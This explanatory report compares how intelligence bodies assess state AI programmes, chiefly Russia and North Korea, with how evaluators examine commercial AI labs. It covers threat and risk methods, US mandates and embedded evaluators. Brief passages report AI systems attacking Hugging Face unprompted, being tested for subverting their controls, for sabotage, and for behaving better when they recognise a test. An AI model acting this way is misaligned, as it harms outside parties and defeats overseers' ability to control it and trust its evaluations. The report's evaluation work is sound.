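# Assessing the Risks of State AI Programmes: Russia, North Korea and How the Task Differs from Evaluating AI Companies

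## State AI programmes and the bodies that assess them

A state AI programme is a government's entire effort to develop, acquire and use artificial intelligence. Ministries write the strategy and distribute the funding. The armed forces want AI for drones, targeting and logistics, and the security services want it for surveillance, hacking and propaganda. Much of the technical work happens in universities and in firms that the state owns or can pressure.

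The boundaries of a state AI programme are often unclear. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent work under heavy government oversight and legal obligations tied to state investment. Both are also commercial AI labs, companies that develop AI models mainly to sell access to them or build products on them. An assessor would include their models when asking what the Chinese military could use in a crisis, but would need evidence of a contract or deployment to include them in what it uses today.

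Three technical terms recur in every assessment. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in FLOP per second. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 in thirty days if they ran continuously. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The American models that US government testers used for comparison in September 2025 no longer qualify, because newer ones have long since overtaken them.

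An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. If a ministry in Pyongyang downloads one, the developer may never find out and cannot take it back. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can read the ministry's requests and close its account. Open weights therefore allow a state to use models it could not build, a difference an assessor might otherwise miss.

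### Threat and risk

A threat assessment is an intelligence judgement of what an actor can do and intends to do. A risk assessment adds the likelihood of harm, the target's vulnerability and the size of the consequences.

North Korean theft shows the difference between threat and risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, publishes a threat assessment every year. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) describes how North Korea places IT workers with falsified credentials in unwitting companies, and puts the country's income from cryptocurrency heists and other financial crime at no less than $1 billion a year. One cryptocurrency exchange might meet every new employee in person and keep most of its customers' coins on machines with no network connection. A second might hire remote staff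 after a video call and give them access to live systems in the first week. Both face the same threat, but the risk to the second is far greater. If North Korea acquired face-swapping software good enough to pass a job interview, the threat would rise for both, but the risk would rise mostly for the second.

An intelligence service can assess the threat from a state AI programme largely alone. To assess the risk, it also needs to know how well the potential victims have defended themselves, information that domestic agencies, companies and hospitals have but foreign intelligence officers usually lack.

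### Who assesses, and what they can see

Intelligence services have the widest access. They can intercept communications, recruit sources inside a ministry and point satellites at a construction site, and they have the best chance of learning what a government intends. They publish only a trimmed version of their findings. Just Security's *Key Takeaways from the Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, written about the 2024 edition, describes analysts from eighteen agencies arguing for months over what to include, how much space to give each threat and how to phrase the key judgements, before they sanitise the text for release. Their access also has limits. ODNI concedes that foreign weapons programmes are harder to detect when they use dual-use technologies. AI is a difficult case because the same chips and the same model can serve a bank and an army.

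Defence research bodies, such as Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, can take apart a captured drone to establish which chip it carries and whether its software can pick out a target without an operator. This provides firm evidence about weapons already in the field, but little about systems still in a data centre. The evidence also arrives late, since armed forces need years, not months, to turn AI into an advantage in battle, according to The Cipher Brief.

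Government testing institutes examine the models themselves. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain has the AI Security Institute. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that CAISI had tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks, and that the Chinese models performed worse. Testing can measure a released model more precisely than a spy could describe it, but it doesn't show who uses the model or for what, and testers can't examine models that a state keeps to itself. According to Perez, China runs models that it has not released, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

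Independent researchers at think tanks, universities and newspapers also assess these programmes, using open sources such as procurement notices, customs records, scientific papers, job advertisements and commercial satellite pictures. Their great advantage is that anyone who doubts a conclusion can look up the same tender or photograph, which outsiders cannot do with an intercepted call. But the state under study decides much of what enters the public record, and it can falsify information as easily as withhold it.

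Commercial AI labs have logs of who asked their models for what, which the other assessing bodies mostly get second-hand. If a user switches to a downloaded open-weight model, those logs don't record their later requests.

### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

ODNI released its 2026 assessment on 18 March, using information available up to 14 March. It limited the paper to the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the next year, and offered policymakers more information in classified settings. Both limits matter when interpreting what the paper leaves out.

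ODNI gives AI roughly a page, in a chapter that also covers quantum computing. It calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and writes that combatants in recent conflicts have already used it to influence targeting and streamline decisions. It adds that AI could help design weapons, shape offensive and defensive cyber operations, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. It also insists that humans must keep control of the machines. It notes that only a few regions develop and make the advanced chips that the largest models depend on.

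China is the only foreign country named in this passage. ODNI calls it "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and credits it with a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and a growing set of foreign partnerships. It does not estimate Chinese compute, name any Chinese models or quantify how far China trails. In the previous edition, ODNI (2025) judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. A year later, ODNI states the 2030 aim as fact, without explaining why it is now certain.

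The AI passage does not mention Russia or North Korea. ODNI describes Russian cyber attacks, sabotage and influence operations, and a North Korean cyber programme that it calls "sophisticated and agile", without saying whether AI plays a part in any of them. Tulsi Gabbard came closest to making a link when she presented the assessment to the Senate as Director of National Intelligence. In her prepared remarks, printed in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as cyber threats and then said that AI would probably accelerate threats in that domain, but she did not specify which countries she meant.

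According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the 2026 US Annual Threat Assessment treats AI as a force that shapes countries and terrorist groups alike, and gives it more prominence than earlier editions did. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, think that ODNI understates the threat from America's adversaries generally, and fault it for hedging on current cyber operations and on Taiwan, but they approve of its treatment of AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" for those adversaries. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees the document as marking a structural shift, with AI, quantum computing and advanced semiconductors now the main components of national power.

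The arrangement suits a technology used in drones, hacking and intelligence analysis, but it is less helpful to anyone assessing a particular state. We learn little from calling AI a multiplier unless we also know what it multiplies and who has it. AI can improve cyber operations, for example, but an assessment of North Korea also depends on whether its hackers have the models, computing hardware and skill to benefit.

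Earlier editions had more to offer here, at least on Russia. ODNI (2024) warned of "rampant deepfakes and misinformation", reported that Russia was making deepfakes and developing the ability to fool experts with them, and suggested that people in war zones might be among the most valuable targets. It also expected governments to turn generative AI against their critics abroad. In 2025 ODNI kept the Russian deepfakes and added AI-enabled anti-drone equipment, which Russia had demonstrated in Ukraine. On the Chinese side it described AI-generated news anchors in pro-China influence campaigns and judged that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate personas. None of this survives in 2026. Disinformation comes up once, in a list of Russian tools for pressure short of war, with no mention of AI. (The silence on North Korea is older, since the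 2025 section on that country does not mention AI either.)

Defense One places the omission in the context of a political campaign. It reports that over two years the Republican party and the Trump administration had pressed social media companies to end moderation, forced universities to stop monitoring misinformation and shut a key office at the State Department. The timing fits, but Defense One has no evidence of how the drafters made the choice, and the limits that ODNI sets for itself could partly explain it. A drop in influence operations is the least likely explanation, because only a year earlier ODNI had predicted that Russian operations would "almost certainly increase in sophistication and volume", and it did not withdraw that judgement in the 2026 text.

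Press accounts of the assessment, including Defense One's, need to be checked against the text. Defense One reports that the 2025 edition gave no intent for the Russian deepfakes, but that edition lists spreading misinformation, influence operations and stoking fear. It also says Gabbard described an August 2025 extortion operation that used an AI tool as "China-run", while her prepared remarks refer only to "cyber actors". An assessor who relied on Defense One's account would attribute the attack to a state, although the published remarks don't attribute it to any country.

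### The US mandates to assess foreign AI

The annual assessment, which covers threats worldwide, has its own legal basis in section 617 of the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. Instructions specifically about foreign AI are newer and are spread across several documents.

The most specific instruction comes from the White House. In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as NIST summarises it, President Trump directed CAISI to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of US and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international AI competition, and the security flaws and foreign influence that may come with using an adversary's AI. Russia and North Korea are adversaries on any ordinary reading, but the instruction to publish names only China. Most of these tasks concern AI systems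 and their spread, while intelligence agencies are responsible for assessing what a foreign general staff intends to do with a model.

CAISI's mandate is also fragile, because a later president can drop an action plan. A House bill listed on the tracking site BillSponsor would require NIST's director to establish the center under statute, if Congress provides the money.

In section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon, which Lawfare describes as a body of senior defence officials. When the compromise bill appeared, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described it as a panel on the military implications of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. An earlier Senate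 bill for a similar committee, also on BillSponsor, would have required members to assess the "technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectory" of America's adversaries towards such a system.

Summaries of the enacted law differ on how much of that duty it kept. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, the committee must analyse adversary developments along with AI risks, meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists strategy, the effects of the technology and resource needs, but does not mention adversaries. In both accounts, the committee exists largely to plan the Pentagon's own use of AI, and foreign programmes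 are at most one item on its agenda.

The intelligence provisions in the same act are mainly defensive. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, and section 6604 directs the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems. Neither section requires an estimate of any foreign state's AI capabilities. A later U.S. Senate intelligence bill, S. 4615, includes a section on the National Security Agency's authority to "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate certain intelligence", but the section's heading does not mention AI.

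Section 1532 could even hinder assessments, because in it Congress barred the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, or more generally from North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case, for purposes that include research and evaluation. A defence laboratory would therefore seem to need a waiver before testing a DeepSeek model's capabilities, although anyone else can download the model from a public website.

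## How assessing a state differs from evaluating a company

Nearly all published methods for judging AI risk come from work on commercial AI labs. These companies let outsiders test their models on negotiated terms, and in autumn 2026 two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. A defence ministry in Moscow or Pyongyang offers neither kind of access, and assessing a state differs in other ways too.

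### How evaluators examine a commercial AI lab

The company starts by writing a safety framework that lists a few abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as enough knowledge of biology to help an amateur make a weapon. For each ability, it sets a capability threshold, a level of skill at which it promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, maintains a survey of the elements these frameworks share. Before releasing a model, the company runs capability evaluations to check whether it has reached a threshold, and publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

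A company that writes the rule, runs the test and announces the result has an obvious conflict of interest, so outsiders do some of the testing. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests, including of offensive hacking, laboratory planning and deception. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI reported that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with private groups. It said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during training) as well as the versions it was about to launch. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests for strategic deception and sabotage that the group ran in July 2026 for the system card of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

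By September, Apollo Research thought that testing a finished model was no longer enough. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where staff run the model. METR had already tried a wider approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

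Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto their findings, but it can demand redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

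METR published two documents on 5 November that show both the value and the limits of such access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers could hardly have learned of that disagreement from a system card. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose this and to list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence shows.

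OpenAI's arrangement, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have an agreed subject. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Transluce will review the company's internal tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) calls it close to contract work.

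OpenAI's outside assessors work under strict conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that exist only inside the company. The announcement says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September.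 OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to further employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

OpenAI has given less access than Altman promised, as its critics say. But Transluce will report publicly which access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text of Transluce's findings. An analyst who studies a secretive state has nobody to ask for access, and so has no list of refused requests.

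### The two tasks side by side

| | Commercial AI lab | State AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | A model, and increasingly the company's controls around it | Models together with the people, weapons and institutions that use them |
| Access | The company grants it by contract | The assessor finds it: intelligence, public records, captured equipment, outside testing |
| Cooperation or deception | Partial cooperation, with redactions | Usually no cooperation, and often denial and deception |
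| Intent | Mainly that of users, thieves and the model itself | Mainly that of the government |
| What counts as dangerous | A model reaches a capability threshold | AI gives the state an advantage in use |
| Who reads the result | The company, its board, regulators, customers and the public | Ministers, commanders and diplomats; the public sees a trimmed version |
| What the reader can do | Delay a release, restrict access, add safeguards | Deter, sanction, defend, negotiate |

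Company evaluators have begun to examine institutions too, so what they assess differs from what state assessors do partly in extent. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities. But what surrounds the model matters even more for a state. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports. In an army, the surroundings also include the drone's camera, the operator's training and the officer who has to decide whether to trust the output, and a model's test score is little guide to any of these.

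Cooperation also changes what a test can measure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model with American models whose developers control access to them. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of three American models without the filters that surround the public versions. With the filters on, it might have recorded a refusal as an inability. For GLM-5.2, it could download the weights and run the model on its own servers. Neither method works for a model that a ministry keeps on a closed network.

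Assessors face deception in both settings, but from different sources. Companies choose what to disclose and tend to describe their products generously. Evaluators of frontier models also worry that the model may recognise a test and behave better during it than in normal use. The company shares that worry and can hand over training records to help settle it. With a state, the organisation that holds the records is also the deceiver. It may hide a working system to keep rivals complacent, or stage a demonstration of one that barely works to frighten them. If METR searches a training run for sabotage and finds none, that is some evidence of its absence, because METR knows what it searched. An analyst who finds no sign of AI in a foreign hacking unit has learned less, because the unit would try to hide any AI it used.

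The biggest difference between the two tasks is intent. METR can reasonably assume that Anthropic would prefer to avoid a disaster, and then ask whether the company is competent to do so. A state may want the outcome that the assessor fears. The same drone software therefore poses a different risk if a government plans to invade a neighbour than if it expects to be invaded, and assessors cannot use a benchmark to distinguish the two cases.

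This also explains why capability thresholds are more useful for evaluating companies than for assessing states. A company needs a rule it can apply before it knows who its customers will be, so it sets a capability level and acts when a model reaches it. A state's opponent already knows who the user is and needs to know how much a model would improve that user's operations over last year's methods, and against the defences they will meet. A model far below every published threshold could still matter if it removes the one obstacle holding back an operation.

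Finally, the reader of a company evaluation can usually influence what the company does. A board can postpone a launch by a month, and a false alarm costs the company some revenue. Foreign readers cannot postpone a Russian deployment and can only respond from outside, in ways that are sometimes dangerous themselves. An exaggerated estimate could lead to sanctions that achieve nothing, or to a rushed weapons programme that the other side feels obliged to match.

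An assessment's readers can also put pressure on the assessor. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but governments have no equivalent rule for a contest between countries. CAISI, which assesses adversary AI, is also the American industry's main contact in government for testing. When it published its DeepSeek results, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". The measurements can still be sound. Anyone can rerun the public benchmarks on the same weights, and for GLM-5.2 CAISI reproduced two of the developer's own results to check its set-up. But readers should judge the scores separately from the political statements that accompany them.

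### One question, asked twice

A commercial AI lab's model could make cyberattacks worse in three ways. A customer could misuse it, a thief could steal its weights, or it could attack someone without being told to, as happened to Hugging Face.

The evaluator first measures the model's skill with its filters off. CAISI's tests include ExploitBench, which has 41 recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit at 16 stages, from crashing the program to running its own code. In CAISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available credit and its Opus 4.8 earned 38%.

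The evaluator then switches the safeguards on and measures how far a user gets before the safeguards stop the work. The next step is to compare the model's help with what attackers can already obtain. If a free model gives the same help, releasing another adds little to what attackers can do. The evaluator separately checks the company's security for the risk of theft, and its records from training and internal use for signs of uncontrolled behaviour. The company then has a fairly definite choice between releasing the model, restricting it to approved users and holding it back.

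When the actor is a secretive state, the assessor has no model to examine, so it starts by asking who does the state's hacking, for what purpose, and what limits them at present. AI helps a hacking unit only if it relieves a shortage that the unit has, and these shortages differ. Some units lack people who can find new software flaws. Others have plenty of skilled intruders but write English so badly that their victims become suspicious, or steal more money than they can launder.

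The assessor next asks which models the unit could get. The unit might use a domestic one, open accounts with foreign companies under false names, or download open weights. CAISI judged the hacking skill of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 similar to that of Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026, and noted that people who run open weights themselves can get around the safeguards. The assessor can therefore treat that level as the minimum for a government with suitable machines. The assessor then looks for traces of use in captured malware, messages to victims and the account records of commercial labs, and asks how well the likely targets have prepared.

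A state with no frontier capability could still pose a serious risk. Expected harm in a month is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average loss from a success. In an invented example, a state unit sends 400 personal messages a month to employees of foreign firms, and 1% of them, or four, lead to a break-in. With a downloaded model, the same staff send 4,000 cruder messages a month. Only 0.5% succeed, but the state has now made 20 break-ins, five times as many, without training a model or scoring above zero on any ranking of national frontier models.

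The same calculation shows how an assessor could overrate the danger. If the unit has only enough skilled intruders to exploit six break-ins a month, the harm rises by half and the other 14 openings go unused. So an analyst who reports only that hackers "use AI" leaves out the more important fact of what they were short of before. The added harm also depends on how much the state already takes. North Korea takes $1 billion or more each year, so if AI added a tenth, that would be at least another $100 million.

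A high capability score can overstate the risk from a company. The lab with the world's strongest model might add little to the number of attacks if it monitors its customers, blocks dangerous requests and guards the model's weights well. This is why company evaluators spend so much time on safeguards. In a state programme the operators are the intended users, so the assessor can't count on safeguards to stop them.

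### Hard cases between state and company

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, on its export blacklist, under its earlier name Zhipu, for helping to modernise the Chinese military. In other respects Z.ai looks like an ordinary company. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and it had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department but doesn't mention the blacklisting in its background on the company. The omission is defensible, because CAISI set out to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and the blacklisting doesn't affect how well GLM-5.2 writes code, though it matters a great deal for judging who might use that code.

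Assessing Chinese labs of this kind therefore requires both methods. An evaluator can test the published model as it would any company's. But it can't embed staff to study the lab's internal work, as METR does at Anthropic, and the US government can't expect its concerns to persuade a Chinese board to delay a launch. Finding out whether the army uses the model takes intelligence work. Private ownership is weak evidence that it doesn't, given the state oversight that Perez describes at Alibaba and Tencent, and the blacklisting doesn't prove that every GLM model serves the army.

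Ownership gives a clearer answer for Sber, Russia's largest bank, which develops the GigaChat language models. The Russian state holds just over half of its shares, so Sber, like other state firms, is by definition part of the state AI programme. But a bank uses language models mostly for banking, so counting all of Sber's AI spending as military effort would overstate the threat. Assessors would also be wrong to treat GigaChat's scores as the limit of Russian capability, because a Russian drone unit or intelligence service can download a better model and nothing obliges it to use the national one. Majority ownership means the state can direct Sber, but the assessor still has to find out what the state has told it to do.

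Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

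An analyst in Beijing assessing the American state programme would be wrong to credit all the best American models to the Pentagon, since one of the leading developers and the military are in court over the terms of use. From METR's reports, the analyst could learn a good deal about what Anthropic's models can do but almost nothing about what American forces have in service. The analyst would need a different estimate for a lab that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, even if its models were no better.

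The dispute also shows that a supplier can have control over a state. A government that rents a model depends on a company that can change it, and the Pentagon treated that dependence as a danger. Governments can avoid it by downloading open weights, but those models are some months behind the best.

### Whether the distinction is dissolving

These cases suggest an objection to the comparison. Commercial labs build the strongest models, and governments increasingly use them. If an army, a spy agency and an advertising firm all run the same product, then an evaluation of the product covers all three, and a separate discipline for states seems unnecessary. The methods are also converging. Company evaluators now study internal procedures, and they have to explain a cyberattack by a company's own systems. Governments are moving towards the company model. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December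 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

Suppose a Russian intelligence unit, a North Korean theft ring and a Danish hospital all download GLM-5.2. All three would get the same score on a test of the weights, so the score gives no reason to worry about two of them and not the third. They differ in what they want, whom they can reach, how skilled their staff are and what they do with a result. When states share models more widely, model tests reveal less about how those states differ, and more of the assessment has to come from the right-hand column of the table.

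This reply holds only if people still do much of the work. In the invented example, a shortage of skilled intruders limited the unit to six break-ins a month. An AI agent that could carry out the intrusion itself would remove that limit, and the model's measured skill would then predict far more of the harm, whoever was using it. Intentions would still determine the targets, but an assessor could no longer assume that a small or poorly trained staff would limit the harm.

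## Setting the scope: harms, intentions and accidents

When a minister asks how dangerous another country's AI is, they are asking several questions at once. The AI might be a drone's targeting software or a chatbot that writes propaganda, and the danger might be to a neighbouring army, foreign banks or the country's own citizens. No single piece of evidence bears on all of these, so the assessor has to break the question into narrower ones.

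A usable question specifies who would act, what harm they would do and to whom, within what period, and compared with what baseline. "Is North Korean AI a threat?" specifies none of these. An analyst could instead ask how much more North Korean hackers will steal from cryptocurrency exchanges by the end of 2027 than they would have stolen without language models. That question is hard to answer, but an analyst can attempt it, and in 2028 others can at least compare the forecast with the actual thefts.

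### The harms to cover

On the battlefield, AI mainly saves time and reduces the need for trained people. A drone with onboard image recognition can finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot, and software that sorts pictures from many sensors can point gunners to a target before it moves. Assessors have plenty of evidence here but can easily misread it. Oleksandr Syrskyi, commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, attributes up to 70% of weapons and equipment losses in the war to unmanned aircraft, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026). Humans pilot many of these aircraft from start to finish, so the figure doesn't measure how much damage AI has done.

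In cyber operations, models help intruders find flaws, write convincing messages and sort through what they steal. ODNI notes that defenders use the same tools to work faster, so the assessor has to estimate the net effect for a given target. These tools may make a large bank more secure but leave a small clinic more exposed if it has nobody to install fixes.

Influence operations need text, pictures and voices in many languages, and AI makes all of them cheap to produce, but these operations were seldom short of material. The Estonian service cites open sources suggesting that Moscow spent about $150 million on Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, using virtually every tool it had, but it did not get the result it wanted. Audiences have to see the material, believe it and act on it, so counting posts measures effort rather than effect. A model can also deliver propaganda directly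 to its users, and the service regards the spread of DeepSeek as a channel for Chinese propaganda in the West.

Repression depends on how many people a security service can pay to watch, read and listen. Suppose 1,000 censors each read 500 messages a day, or half a million in total. If a language model screens 50 million messages and passes on the half million most suspicious, the same staff can cover a hundred times as many. Similar tools can identify exiles on social media or imitate a relative's voice to frighten them. Most of the victims live outside the assessing country, so a national threat assessment can easily leave them out. ODNI's 2026 statement to the Senate, for example, does not mention the use of AI for repression. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives this harm far more weight, listing a lasting authoritarian regime among the four main dangers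 of advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI.

When evaluators of AI companies assess the risk from weapons of mass destruction, they worry chiefly about a chatbot coaching an amateur. A state with a weapons programme already employs chemists and biologists, and ODNI judges that North Korea maintains chemical and biological weapons capabilities. Such a state has little need for coaching, but AI could still help it overcome a specific obstacle, such as a production step that nobody in the country has mastered.

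AI in nuclear command could interpret radar and satellite data, warn of an attack or recommend a response. The obvious danger is a false warning. A less obvious danger is that AI could help a rival find a country's submarines and mobile launchers. A government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early, even if its own software works perfectly.

A state can also pass AI systems to its partners, giving them drones or software they could not have built. Customs officers might intercept a shipment of drones, but they would not see a copied model. ODNI expects Russia, China, Iran and North Korea to keep cooperating selectively, mostly in pairs, and notes that Iran got very little help from the other three when it was under attack. Good relations between governments are therefore weak evidence of a transfer. North Korea, however, gained equipment and combat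 experience from Russia's war. Partners can also take technology without permission, and the Estonian service reports that North Korean diplomats now gather intelligence in Russia and China too.

Accidents and loss of control inside a secret programme complete the list. They need separate treatment, because nobody intends them.

These harms overlap. If Russia gave North Korea targeting software and a North Korean unit used it to fire on South Korea, the assessor should count the damage only once. An assessor may leave out a harm, for lack of time or because it falls on another country's citizens, but should tell readers, who will otherwise assume there is no cause for concern.

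### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

For each harm, the assessor splits the threat into capability, intention and opportunity. An estimate of deliberate harm needs all three, because a hacking unit may have the skill and the orders to shut down a power station but no route into its network. *Oil industry has new risk factor*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that the US Defense Department defines a threat as an adversary with intent, capability *or* opportunity to cause loss or damage. That definition suits a watch list, where any one of them may justify attention.

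Risk then combines the threat with the target's vulnerability and the consequences. In terms of probability:

expected loss = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds if tried × loss if it succeeds

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) defines vulnerability, the middle term, as the conditional probability that protective systems or infrastructure fail. The council, an American scientific advisory body, thought this scheme sound for organising information. But outside natural disasters, it found none of the department's methods good enough to support decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested.

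A hostile government, unlike an earthquake, studies its target before it strikes, so the terms of the formula depend on one another. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that a foreign service has found a flaw in its network. If the service has found one, it attacks with a probability of 80% and succeeds 90% of the time. If it hasn't, both figures are 10%. An analyst who averages each term separately gets a 45% chance of attack and a 50% chance of success, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of a successful attack. The correct figure is 36.5%, which comes from multiplying the terms within each case and then averaging the two results.

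Cox (2009), in *Improving Antiterrorism Risk Analysis*, criticises the product formula as a guide to spending on defence. According to a summary by SecurityInfoWatch (2009), the objections include that the formula neglects these correlations and that risks do not simply add up. For example, if two power lines back each other up, losing either one does almost no harm, but losing both blacks out a city.

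Many offices avoid probabilities and instead score each term from 1 to 5, then multiply the scores. This is worse because the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose, as an invented example, that petty online fraud scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, while sabotage of a port scores 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so the port comes first. It would be just as legitimate to label the same five steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps their order. Fraud would then get 16 × 1 = 16 and the port 2 × 4 = 8, so fraud would come first, although the harms themselves are the same.

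Scores also hide differences at the top of the scale. ODNI estimates that North Korea's cryptocurrency heists probably brought in $2 billion in 2025. If the highest step on a severity scale is "over $1 billion", those heists and a nuclear war get the same score. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, calls this range compression and counts it among 24 problems with such methods. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains a theorem by Cox, which shows that a grid of likelihood and impact scores can rank risks worse than a random order would when the more damaging events are less likely. State AI harms tend to follow that pattern, since fraud happens every day and is far less damaging than a nuclear error, which may never happen.

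Krisper would replace the scores with fully quantitative estimates. That works for theft, because investigators can count past losses. For repression or nuclear command it invites false precision, which the National Research Council found in some of the department's models. The council also rejected putting very different risks on a common scale, and preferred to compare them side by side. An assessor can follow both Krisper and the council by giving one range for money lost to cybercrime and another for people detained through repression, without adding them together. Ministers then have to decide for themselves how much a detained dissident matters against a robbed bank, whereas a multiplied score would include that weighting without their noticing.

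### Baselines and time horizons

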